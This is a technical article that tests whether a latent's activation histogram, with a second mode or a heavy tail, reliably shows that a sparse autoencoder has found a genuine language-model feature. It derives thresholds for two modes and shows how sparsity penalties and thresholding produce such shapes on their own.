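# Activation distribution shape as a test of genuine features in sparse autoencoders

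## Sparse autoencoders, genuine features and artifacts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At each layer, the larger network turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into an activation vector, a long list of numbers. The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction matches one thing the network represents, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Some directions appear to, but others are by-products of the SAE's training. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody has a list of what the network represents to check the dictionary against.

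One suggested test of whether a direction is a genuine feature is to plot a histogram of how strongly it responds across many tokens. The direction passes if the histogram has a second hump or a long tail. If this worked, it would be very easy to run, since it requires neither human judgement nor intervening on the network.

### More features than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. This makes single neurons, the obvious thing to study, hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

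The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks but warned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real ones. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

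In the standard model an activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = Σ fᵢwᵢ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value on the current token, usually zero. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Past that number some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up part of the others. This is interference.

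Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so the network holds only the number h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A readout that treats a positive h as "feature 1 is on" and a negative h as "feature 2 is on" is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². This readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 if each feature is on for one token in a hundred. A linear readout, with no cut-off at zero, explains at most half.

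So rare features can share space with little interference, as long as something discards the small leftovers. With thousands of features, each leftover is tiny. A bound in the same survey implies that 4,096 unit-length directions in 512 dimensions have a root-mean-square inner product of at least about 0.04. But a readout adds up the leftovers from every feature active on the token.

### How an SAE looks for the directions

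An SAE tries to undo this packing without knowing the directions in advance. In the design of Bricken and colleagues it has one hidden layer, wider than the vector it receives:

f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line, the encoder, subtracts a bias c from the activation vector, multiplies the result by a matrix W, adds a second bias b, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry fᵢ of the output belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. A latent's value is called its pre-activation before the ReLU and its activation afterward. These fᵢ are the SAE's estimates and may differ from the network's own fᵢ above. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the columns of D, each weighted by its latent's activation. Each column is a direction of length one.

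Training adjusts W, D and the biases to minimise, on average over many activation vectors,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of activation and so pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the SAE trades for sparsity. The decoder columns must have length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the columns to match, with no gain in sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

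The L1 penalty grows with the size of activations as well as their number, which biases them towards zero. Two later designs avoid this. The TopK SAE (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*) keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU SAE (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024, *Jumping Ahead*) gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above unchanged. Its training penalty depends on the number of active latents.

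### Latents, features and what people can describe

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for an SAE's hidden units and for what those units are supposed to find. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead defines a latent as a learned encoder-decoder component and a feature as a property of the model that such a component may capture. This distinction matters here because the question is when a latent captures a feature. A genuine feature is a variable that the network itself represents along a direction. An artifact is a latent, or some part of a latent's behaviour, that exists because of the SAE's objective or training.

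Two other words often stand in for "genuine", and they shouldn't. A latent is monosemantic if it responds to one concept only. It is interpretable if somebody can write a description that predicts when it fires. In practice that somebody is often a language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, outline the usual procedure: show the model texts with high and low values of the latent, ask what the high ones share, then have a model label further texts for that concept and measure how well the labels agree with the latent's values. (Their own definition of an interpretable feature requires a single concept, which folds the two properties into one.)

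A network can have a genuine feature that is not monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron, either on or off, and four mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours this second option. The network then really represents "A or B", and a latent that recovered this feature perfectly would be polysemantic.

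A monosemantic latent can also be hard to describe at first. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents responded to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text.

The most important case for a test of genuineness is a latent that is easy to describe but probably not a feature of the network. Small dictionaries produced latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a capital P at the start of a word. Bricken and colleagues think the network has many separate P features for different contexts, which a small dictionary combines into one latent. If they are right, no feature in the network corresponds to the single P latent. Shi and colleagues raise a broader doubt by reporting that SAEs whose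 directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Conversely, latents that look like artifacts may be genuine features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, and researchers had suspected that these "dense" latents were artifacts. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that dense latents occupy from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. This suppressed the formation of new dense latents, which is hard to explain if training produces them regardless of its input. The result suggests that many dense latents reflect something in the network.

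Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The third level is recovering a feature's direction. The fifth is showing that the network's behaviour depends on the feature, which requires an intervention, such as deleting the feature and watching the output change. A histogram of activations involves no intervention, so at best it is evidence about a feature's direction.

The main artifacts that such a test would have to catch are these:

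- Dead latents never fire. Bricken and colleagues counted 168 among their 4,096.
- Ultralow-density latents fire on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of them make sense to a reader. The same dictionary had 292.
- Shrinkage is the L1 penalty's downward pull on activations, which leaves them smaller than the feature's real value.
- False positives occur when interference lifts a latent above its threshold although its feature is absent.
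- Splitting spreads one feature over several latents, as when "math" gives way to "algebra" and "geometry" in the larger dictionaries that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discuss.
- Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, because a more specific latent has taken over some of its tokens.

Only the first two are reasons to reject a whole latent. The others distort latents that may well track something real, and splitting may not even be a fault, since the finer pieces may themselves be features of the network.

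### The claim under test

The argument for the histogram starts from the idea that a genuine feature is either on or off. Take a direction v that lines up with feature i, and project activation vectors onto it:

v·x = (v·wᵢ)fᵢ + interference.

On most tokens the feature is off, so the projection consists only of interference, which produces a hump near zero. On the few tokens where the feature is on, the same interference is added to a substantial value. If that value is roughly constant, a second hump appears. If it varies a lot, the result is a heavy tail. A direction that lines up with no feature picks up small contributions from many features, so its projections should form one hump. The claim is therefore that a direction is a genuine feature if its projections have a second mode or a heavy tail, and an artifact otherwise.

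A similar picture is common among people who build SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the JumpReLU threshold with a sketch in which the pre-activation is high when the feature is active and low, though not always negative, when it is inactive. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, every feature is on or off by construction, and its average strength when on is between 4 and 5, typically with a spread of about 0.5. A test on such data can show whether an SAE finds on/off features, but it can't show that language models contain them.

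Genuine features may not all switch on and off. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) allows a feature to occupy several dimensions. It illustrates this with a circle that SAEs of 4, 8 and 24 latents divide into arcs, with each latent firing on its own arc. As a point moves round the circle, a latent's activation can rise and fall smoothly, with no gap between off and on. A bimodal distribution can also arise without an on/off feature, because points spread evenly round the circle pile up at the two ends when projected onto a fixed line in its plane.

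There is little published support for the claim. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen latent, uses 205 latents from two public collections of SAEs. Its selection table includes five chosen for having a "bimodal activation density", and it cites earlier work as describing such latents as particularly high quality. That work, a 2024 essay on SAEs for text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole sentences), makes a different claim. It plots the distribution of log firing rates across all the latents in a dictionary. A spike on the left contained dead latents and latents that very rarely fired, and a smaller bump on the right contained interpretable ones. The essay treats a prominent right-hand bump as a sign that the SAE as a whole trained well, and does not discuss the shape of any single latent's activations.

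The mismatch may come from the word "density", which in SAE papers usually means a latent's firing rate, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Each latent has a single firing rate, and a single number can't have two modes. Whatever caused the mismatch, the claim depends on the on-or-off argument, not on an earlier finding.

"Bimodal" itself has at least four uses in this literature:

- One latent's activations across tokens. Bricken and colleagues describe a latent for the abbreviation of the journal PLOS ONE as bimodal in this sense.
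- Firing rates across all the latents of a dictionary. In one of their dictionaries the rates cluster around one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand. Neel Nanda's replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, also found two clusters, with about 60% of latents in the rare one.
- Similarity between dictionaries. Huben, in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared each decoder direction in one dictionary with its closest match in a larger one, and found peaks near cosine similarities of 0.3 and 1.
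- One latent's effects on output tokens. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues barely changes the odds of most tokens and strongly raises those of a small separate group, mainly pieces of Arabic characters.

The claim under test concerns the first of these, the values of one latent over many tokens. An SAE sets most activations to exactly zero, so almost any latent shows a spike at zero and some positive values elsewhere, whether or not it is genuine. A second mode is therefore informative only if it appears among the nonzero activations, or in the pre-activations or projections before thresholding. The PLOS ONE latent is an awkward first example because Bricken and colleagues call it monosemantic in the larger of its two modes, which leaves open that the smaller mode holds something else. The second mode could then mean that two concepts share the latent, rather than that one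 concept is switching on and off.

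## What distribution a rare feature should produce

A rare feature produces a second hump only if it is strong enough relative to everything else along its direction. Simple probability theory gives the required strength. It also shows that many genuine features would never produce a second hump, and some would not even produce a noticeable tail.

### Signal, interference and noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". To look at one of these features alone, project the vector onto that feature's own direction wᵢ, which has length one:

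z = wᵢ·x = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) + wᵢ·ε

The sum over the other features is the interference. Each active one adds its value multiplied by its overlap with wᵢ. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) divides the projection in the same way. The final term, ε, is noise, which is whatever the features don't explain. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) assumes that ε is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), but only to keep the math tractable.

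The shape of the histogram depends mainly on one ratio:

d = (strength of the feature when on) / (standard deviation of interference plus noise)

We can estimate d roughly by treating feature directions as random. In m dimensions, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. If n other features are active on a typical token, each with strength a, the interference has a variance of about a²n/m. Ignoring the noise, d is then about √(m/n), or about 5 with 512 dimensions and 20 other active features. The total number of features in the network doesn't affect this estimate.

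### Why everything else looks roughly Gaussian

Interference is a sum of many small contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian if the contributions are independent and none dominates, even when each is far from Gaussian. A footnote in *Toy Models of Superposition* applies this to sparse features, which are each very non-Gaussian but look more and more Gaussian as more of them are superposed.

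How close the interference is to Gaussian depends on n, the number of active features. A common measure of tail weight is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavy tails. The interference has an excess kurtosis of about 3/n if all active features have the same strength, and about 18/n if their strengths follow an exponential distribution. With 20 active features, these values are 0.15 and 0.9.

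A genuine feature has to stand out against the distributions produced by directions that match no feature. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984 that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian under two conditions, whatever other structure the data has. The conditions, as stated in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008), are that nearly all the data vectors have about the same length and nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular.

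The corners of a cube centred on the origin satisfy both conditions and show how well a random projection can hide structure. In m dimensions, they represent m on/off features, each on half the time. Their projection onto any axis is bimodal, with just two values, but their projection onto most other directions is close to Gaussian. In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) therefore warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian.

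Meckes also quantified the theorem for a fixed dimension. For a given smooth summary of the histogram, the typical departure from the Gaussian value is of order 1/√m or smaller. The expected number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian one grows at least exponentially with m. But the constant in the underlying bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at a few thousand dimensions. It therefore can't show that a non-Gaussian direction is very unlikely to turn up by luck, which would have strongly supported the histogram test.

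In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) projected activations from a million token positions onto 32,768 random directions per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They first scaled every activation vector to length one, because a few tokens have very large ones. The projections onto random directions stayed close to Gaussian, while those onto SAE decoder directions did not. A Gaussian is therefore a reasonable baseline for random directions in these models, but a weaker one for SAE latents, whose directions are learned.

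### When the Gaussian approximation fails

The approximation is poor when few features are active. Dümbgen and Zerial consider a case where the number of active features varies across data points according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The projection is then a mixture of mean-zero Gaussians, each with variance proportional to its number of active features. With an average of three active features, about 5% of tokens have no active features, so their projection is exactly zero, and the excess kurtosis of the mixture is 1.

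Very large activations on a few tokens have a similar effect. Diaconis and Freedman also showed that when vectors differ in length but nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular, most projections approach a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians whose variances are proportional to the squared lengths. Dümbgen and Zerial credit them with this result and prove that its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. According to *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012), the mixture is close to a single Gaussian when the data has independent coordinates. The mixture's excess kurtosis is three times the variance of the squared length, divided by the square of its mean. If one token in a hundred has a vector five times as long as the rest, excess kurtosis is about 11 along most directions, whether or not they match a feature.

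Differences in vector length alone can't produce a second hump, because every Gaussian in the mixture peaks at zero. Long vectors that point in the same direction can produce one, because their projections onto a random direction will usually form a small separate cluster. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it allows exceptions among a small fraction of the data, and a feature that is active on one token in a thousand also involves only a small fraction of the data.

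Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that activations along random directions in the protein model ESM3 were close to Gaussian in one layer and far from it in another. The largest of 100,000 Gaussian values should be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. For a random direction in layer 8, it was 4.5. In layer 29, the median over 5,000 random directions was 8.0, so a long tail in that layer is weak evidence that a direction is special. Most of the 454 model-layer combinations in their study were close enough to Gaussian for their formulas to work well.

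They also describe two other departures from a Gaussian centered at zero. Some networks have a large constant offset in their activations, which shifts the whole histogram without changing its shape. Subtracting the mean corrects this. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) carry 99% of the variance. A random projection of its activations is therefore mostly a sum of four quantities, too few for the central limit theorem to make the distribution approximately Gaussian.

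Correlated features are harder to deal with. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studied how networks compress records of which words occur in pieces of internet text. The networks arranged features by how often they occurred together, so that interference between active features was constructive. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls it "structural interference" when features share dimensions because of real structure in the data.

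If two features each have a strength of 5 background standard deviations and an overlap of 0.4, the projection onto the first is about 7 when both fire and about 2 when only the second fires. If they nearly always fire together, the histogram's second hump moves further out and becomes easier to see. If the second feature often fires alone, it broadens the main hump towards the gap between the humps.

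Correlated features can also produce a second hump in the histogram for a direction that matches no single feature. If ten features always switch on together and each has an overlap of 0.2 with the direction, they add up to twice the strength of one feature. The group may itself be a feature, but we can't tell from the histogram.

### How strong an on/off feature must be

Suppose the background is Gaussian, and shift and scale it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A feature that equals d on a fraction p of tokens, and zero on the rest, gives the projection this density:

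g(z) = (1 − p)φ(z) + pφ(z − d), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π)

This distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, but such a mixture may have just one mode (local peak). The average heights of men and women, for example, differ too little for the combined distribution to have two peaks.

A peak or a dip can occur only where the slope of g is zero:

(1 − p)zφ(z) = p(d − z)φ(z − d)

All solutions lie between 0 and d. In that range, taking logarithms of both sides shows that g falls wherever the following function is positive and rises wherever it is negative:

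h(z) = ln(z/(d − z)) − dz + d²/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)

Near z = 0, h is very negative, and near z = d it is very positive. So g rises at first and falls at the end, which gives it at least one peak. For a second peak, h has to become positive, drop below zero again, and then recover. Its own slope is zero where z(d − z) = 1, which has two separate solutions only if d is greater than 2. Write s = √(d² − 4). The larger solution, x = (d + s)/2, is where h reaches the bottom of its drop. Substituting x into h, and using d − x = 1/x, gives the condition for two modes:

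2 ln x − ds/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) < 0

When p is at most one half and d is greater than 2, no other condition is needed, because h is always positive at the smaller solution. For example, if p = 0.001 and d = 5, then s is 4.58 and x is 4.79. The left side is 3.13 − 11.46 + 6.91 = −1.42, which is negative, so the distribution has two modes.

The thresholds below are the smallest values of d at each firing rate. Since d is about √(m/n), each threshold also limits how many equally strong features can be active at once. These limits are for 512 dimensions.

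| Firing rate p | Smallest d with two modes | Most features active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 128 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 4.7 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 5.2 | 19 |
| 0.000001 | 6.1 | 14 |

A rarer feature must be stronger to produce a second mode, but the required strength grows slowly. The limit on how many features are active at once may matter more in practice. Simon and colleagues let 64 latents fire per token by default. If 64 equally strong features were active in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional vectors, d would be about 3.5, and a feature present on fewer than about 7% of tokens would not have a second mode.

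Their synthetic data show the same thing with features that exist by construction. They placed 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions and switched on five at a time, with an average strength of 1.3. The interference along a true feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so d is about 2.9. A feature that is on for 5% of samples, like these, needs a d of about 3.6 to show a second hump. The Gaussian approximation is not accurate with only five active features, but 2.9 is far enough below 3.6 that most of these directions should show one hump.

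Even above the threshold, the second hump is small. At p = 0.001 and d = 5, it is about a thousandth as high as the main hump, so it would be invisible on a linear vertical axis. The dip between the two humps is only 13% lower than the second peak.

The second mode is even harder to detect if the latent's direction doesn't exactly match the feature's. If the cosine similarity between them is 0.9, a feature with d = 5 contributes only 4.5, and at p = 0.001 the second mode disappears. The feature's strength may also vary from token to token, which can have the same effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial features whose strengths follow a Gaussian cut off at zero. With a mean strength of 5 and the same firing rate, there is a second mode only if the standard deviation is below about 1.25, a quarter of the mean.

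### A graded feature has a tail and no second hump

Superposition does not require a feature's strength to be nearly constant. *Toy Models of Superposition* used strengths spread evenly between zero and one, but describes that choice in a footnote as arbitrary and says that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be very natural. An exponential distribution makes weak activations common and stronger ones progressively rarer.

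An on/off feature and a graded feature might each be present on one token in a thousand, with a mean strength of 5 when present. The on/off feature has strength 5 whenever it is present, while the graded feature's strength follows an exponential distribution.

The on/off feature gives the histogram two modes, as calculated above, but the graded feature gives it only one. The graded feature's contribution, blurred by the background, peaks near z = 1.5 and keeps falling after that. The background is so much larger around 1.5 that this peak isn't visible in the histogram, which just has a long shoulder to the right of the main hump.

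The kurtosis comparison goes the other way. When independent variables add, so do their fourth cumulants (the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance), and a Gaussian's is zero. For the on/off feature this gives

excess kurtosis = d⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [1 + d²p(1 − p)]²

which is 0.59 here. For a rare feature with any distribution of strengths, a good approximation is

excess kurtosis ≈ pE[f⁴] / (1 + pE[f²])²

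where E[f⁴] and E[f²] are the averages of the fourth and second powers of the strength when the feature is present. For a constant strength of 5, E[f⁴] is 625. For an exponential strength with mean 5 it is 24 times as large, and the excess kurtosis is 13.6.

Other features show other combinations:

| Feature | Modes | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| On/off, p = 0.001, strength 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| On/off, p = 0.001, strength 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
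| Exponential strength, p = 0.001, mean 5 | 1 | 13.6 |
| Strength spread evenly from 0 to 10, p = 0.001 | 1 | 1.9 |
| On/off, p = 0.5, strength 5 | 2 | −1.5 |

The balanced on/off feature in the last row has negative excess kurtosis because its values cluster on either side of the mean, with little in the tails. By the formula, an on/off feature has negative excess kurtosis whenever it is on for between about 21% and 79% of tokens. A test that requires high kurtosis would reject such a feature, even if its two humps were clearly separated.

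So bimodality and tail weight are different signals, and a genuine feature may show only one of them. The on/off feature with strength 4 barely shows either. Its excess kurtosis is 0.2, close to the 0.15 that interference from 20 equally strong features produces alone. The clearly bimodal feature has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, which is still less than the 0.9 produced by 20 interfering features with exponentially distributed strengths.

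"Tail mass", the share of tokens far from the centre, also depends on the threshold used. Per million tokens, the on/off feature's projection exceeds 4 on about 870 tokens and the graded feature's on about 490. At a threshold of 8, the counts are about 1 for the on/off feature and 206 for the graded feature. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so it is affected mostly by extreme values, and the graded feature has far more of these.

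### Telling which tokens contain the feature

The same model gives the projection at which a token is more likely than not to contain the on/off feature. This is where the two components of the density are equal, (1 − p)φ(z) = pφ(z − d), so

z = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

For p = 0.001 and d = 5, the cut-off z is 2.5 + 1.38, or about 3.9. The halfway point, 2.5, would be a bad cut-off because the feature is so rare. In a million tokens, about 6,200 without the feature would exceed 2.5 by chance, compared with 994 that have it. About 52 tokens without the feature would exceed 3.9, compared with 868 that have it.

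For the graded feature, the corresponding cut-off is about 4.1, but only 45% of the tokens that contain the feature lie above it. On the other 55%, the feature is too weak to distinguish from interference by the projection alone.

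## How sparsity penalties shape the distributions they are judged by

The previous section dealt with projections onto a fixed direction, but most published histograms show an SAE's activations. A nonlinearity has set most of these activations to zero, and training selected the latent's direction because it gives sparse activations. Either difference can produce a heavy tail or a separate hump even when the network has no corresponding feature.

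### What the cut-off does

One on/off feature from the previous section is present on one token in a thousand, with a strength of 5 background standard deviations. Its projections have two humps, with a dip between them at about 4.2. A JumpReLU latent with its threshold at the dip removes almost all of the lower hump. Per million tokens, it keeps about 788 that contain the feature and 13 that don't, and their activations form a single hump that peaks just below 5. A ReLU latent with a bias of −4.2 keeps the same tokens but subtracts 4.2 from each activation, so the hump starts at zero.

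A latent that works almost perfectly has only one mode among its nonzero activations. The sign to look for is a peak well above the threshold, because interference alone would produce a histogram that is highest at the threshold and falls from there.

The cut-off also creates heavy tails. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is pure Gaussian noise, and its bias lowers the noise by three standard deviations. The ReLU then leaves the latent above zero on only 0.13% of tokens and raises its excess kurtosis from zero to about 3,600. The heaviest-tailed feature in the previous section reached only 13.6 because its kurtosis was measured on projections. When a variable is nearly always zero, its kurtosis is roughly inversely proportional to its firing rate, whatever the distribution of its nonzero values. High kurtosis in a latent's activations therefore mostly shows that the latent rarely fires.

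TopK causes a different problem, because a latent's threshold depends on the other latents and changes from token to token. Suppose the latent is again Gaussian noise, and the threshold varies independently around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. TopK almost always zeroes a value of 2.5 and nearly always keeps a value of 3.5, but 3.5 is rarer. The values it keeps form a hump that peaks near 3, with a density about a hundred times lower at 2 than at the peak. With the spike at zero, this histogram looks just like that of an on/off feature.

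BatchTopK, a variant that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so its threshold varies less. After training, they replace it with a single fixed threshold for all latents, so the threshold no longer varies.

Pre-activations avoid all of these problems, so they are a better thing to plot. But they still depend on a direction that training chose.

### Shrinkage

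One dimension is enough to show the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens and 0 on the rest, with no interference. If the SAE outputs a when the feature is on, its average loss is

L(a) = p[(1 − a)² + λa]

The slope is zero when −2(1 − a) + λ = 0, so the best output is

a = 1 − λ/2

The SAE therefore reconstructs a feature of strength 1 as 1 − λ/2. The firing rate p cancels out, so rare and common features shrink by the same amount. More generally, the SAE reconstructs a feature of strength f as f − λ/2, or as zero if f is below λ/2.

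Subtracting a fixed amount from the activations barely changes the shape of the histogram. A hump moves towards zero but is still a hump. If the feature's strengths follow an exponential distribution, the activations that stay above zero follow the same distribution, because cutting the start off an exponential curve and sliding the rest down to zero gives back the same curve. The subtraction removes only features too weak to stay above zero.

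*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that activations can shrink without any L1 penalty. In one example, two opposed features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 on the same token. Only the difference remains, so the SAE assigns 0.2 to one feature and 0 to the other. Its reconstruction is exact, so training has no error to correct. In another example, three features spread evenly around a circle have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE recovers 0.3, 0 and 0.

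They prove that this problem goes away when features are extremely sparse, because two of them then almost never occur together. If two opposed on/off features occasionally do, the histogram of a latent for the stronger one should have its main hump at 1.0 and a small extra hump at 0.2. The extra hump comes from overlap with the other feature, but a test for multiple modes would count it.

### Sparse training selects for heavy tails

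A sparse objective favours latents that are usually zero and occasionally large. To see how strongly, compare latents that explain the same amount of variance. Suppose a latent has the value v on a fraction p of tokens and zero elsewhere. Its average squared value is pv², which we can fix at 1, so v is 1/√p. Then

average L1 penalty = pv = √p

average fourth power = pv⁴ = 1/p

With the average square fixed at 1, the average fourth power is the kurtosis (before subtracting 3, and ignoring the small mean). The penalty is therefore one over the square root of the kurtosis. A latent that is on half the time has a penalty of 0.71, while one that is on for one token in a thousand has a penalty of 0.03. Among latents that are equally useful for reconstruction, the L1 penalty selects for the heaviest tail.

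The histogram test is thus partly circular. If SAE latents have heavier tails than random directions, as *ICA Lens* found for their decoder directions, this could be because SAEs find real features. It could also be because training selects for heavy tails and would have found some anyway. To separate the two explanations, we need to know how heavy the tails found by such a search would be if the data contained no real features.

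### Finding humps in pure noise

Statisticians have studied this question as projection pursuit, a method that searches for directions along which data look non-Gaussian. Bickel, Kur and Nadler's *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (2018) shows that what such a search can find in Gaussian noise depends on how the number of data points, N, compares with the number of dimensions, m.

If m is much larger than N, the search can find a direction that gives almost any distribution. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) gives a version of their theorem in which, for any distribution with mean zero, some direction makes the projected noise look like that distribution. This makes sense because choosing a direction means choosing m numbers to control only N projections.

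At the other extreme, if N is much larger than m, every direction looks Gaussian. When N and m are comparable, some projections of the noise are non-Gaussian, but only to a limited extent. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) derives bounds on which distributions are possible in this case. Even if a suitable direction exists, it may be too hard to find. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) works out which of the possible distributions can be found by a broad class of algorithms that includes many gradient-based ones.

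In the middle case, the limit restricts how far the search can move the points of a Gaussian histogram to give it another shape. Huang and colleagues derive a root-mean-square movement of at most roughly √(m/N) standard deviations, so the squared movements of all N points add up to at most about m. The search can concentrate this total in a few points or spread it over many.

To find a direction along which a few noise tokens have large projections, we can pick any r tokens, add up their vectors, and use the sum as the direction. In m dimensions, each of the r tokens then has a projection of about √(m/r), give or take 1, while the other tokens stay centred on zero. With 768 dimensions and 20 chosen tokens, those projections are around 6.2. In a sample of a million tokens, that is far enough out to form a second mode, even though we chose the 20 tokens arbitrarily.

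The problem for the histogram test is limited because the false hump is tiny. The number of tokens in the hump, r, can be at most about 31 if the hump is to lie 5 standard deviations out in 768 dimensions. A search that started with tokens already far out could include more, but a rare false hump should still contain fewer tokens than there are dimensions. A false hump cannot contain one token in a thousand once there are more than a few hundred tokens per dimension.

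SAE training is usually far beyond that point. Bricken and colleagues used about 16 million activation vectors per dimension. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, so they had about 217,000 tokens per dimension. The exceptions are SAEs trained on narrow datasets. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained some on 20,000 examples of a single task, using 64-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small. At about 312 examples per dimension, a small false hump is just about possible.

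Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than these counts suggest. The search can also have fewer than m dimensions if it is confined to a subspace. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) analyses how such restrictions affect searches based on kurtosis. An easy safeguard in either case is to plot the histogram on tokens that the SAE did not train on. The direction constructed above has no connection to new tokens, so its hump would disappear.

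Noise is therefore a poor explanation for most heavy-tailed latents, which probably reflect some structure in the activations. But that structure could be a fragment of a feature or a blend of several, either of which would also appear in fresh data.

### Splitting

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues found a split feature in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L".

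If the original feature was on/off, each fragment should be on/off too, but on fewer tokens. Splitting a feature that fires on 1% of tokens into ten equal parts raises the strength needed for a second mode only from 4.1 to 4.7 standard deviations. Most fragments of a strong feature would therefore pass the test, whether or not the network represents them separately. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a different method, which needs labels. They train a classifier on one latent and check whether adding another clearly improves it.

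Makelov and colleagues found that their SAEs split a binary attribute into ten or more latents, when two should be enough. The attribute was which of two names came first, which GPT-2 Small tracks when completing sentences about one person giving something to another. Each latent fired on a small set of examples with the same name order, and these sets had little overlap and no clear meaning. The fragments were more alike across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

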